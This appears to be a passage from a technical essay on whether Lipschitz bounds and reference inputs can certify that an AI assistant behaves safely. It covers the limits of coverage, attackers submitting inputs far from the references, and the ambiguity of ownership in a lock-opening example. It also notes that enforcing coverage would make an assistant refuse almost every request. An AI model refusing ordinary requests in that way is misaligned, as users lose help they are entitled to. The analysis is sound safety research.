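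People can often judge a general assistant's individual responses to reference requests, at least for short tasks. Longer tasks may require methods such as debate. But if the output is free text, the allowed change m is a problem, because inserting "not" into an acceptable answer can make it dangerous. The argument applies better if the system only produces scores for actions such as "comply" and "refuse", although a decision to comply does not determine what the assistant then writes.

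No frontier language model seems to have a published Lipschitz bound, and the most accurate transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained also had a vacuous one. A useful bound would rule out a model that behaves well at the reference inputs but badly at other inputs nearby. LipNeXt suggests that better designs could eventually provide such bounds for larger and more capable systems.

References can't feasibly cover all possible requests unless the requests are very short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. If ρ allows up to five replaced tokens, each reference covers about 10³¹ texts, so covering them all would take more than 10⁴³⁸ references. Most of these texts are nonsense, but an attacker could still submit them. The designers could enforce coverage by making the system refuse any request too far from a reference. This wouldn't affect the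 heater within its normal range, but the assistant would refuse almost every request that didn't closely match the wording of a reference.

The distance premise may be the hardest to meet, because better training would not supply it. Two prescriptions that differ by a single digit can require opposite decisions, and so can two identical requests. For example, whether an assistant should explain how to open a lock without its key may depend on who owns the lock, and the request may not include that information. Identical requests from the owner and from someone else are at distance zero under any measure of the text, so no radius separates them. The designers can give the system more information, such as proof of ownership, or allow only answers that are acceptable whoever is asking. Either way, they have to decide which facts matter before they can choose a distance.
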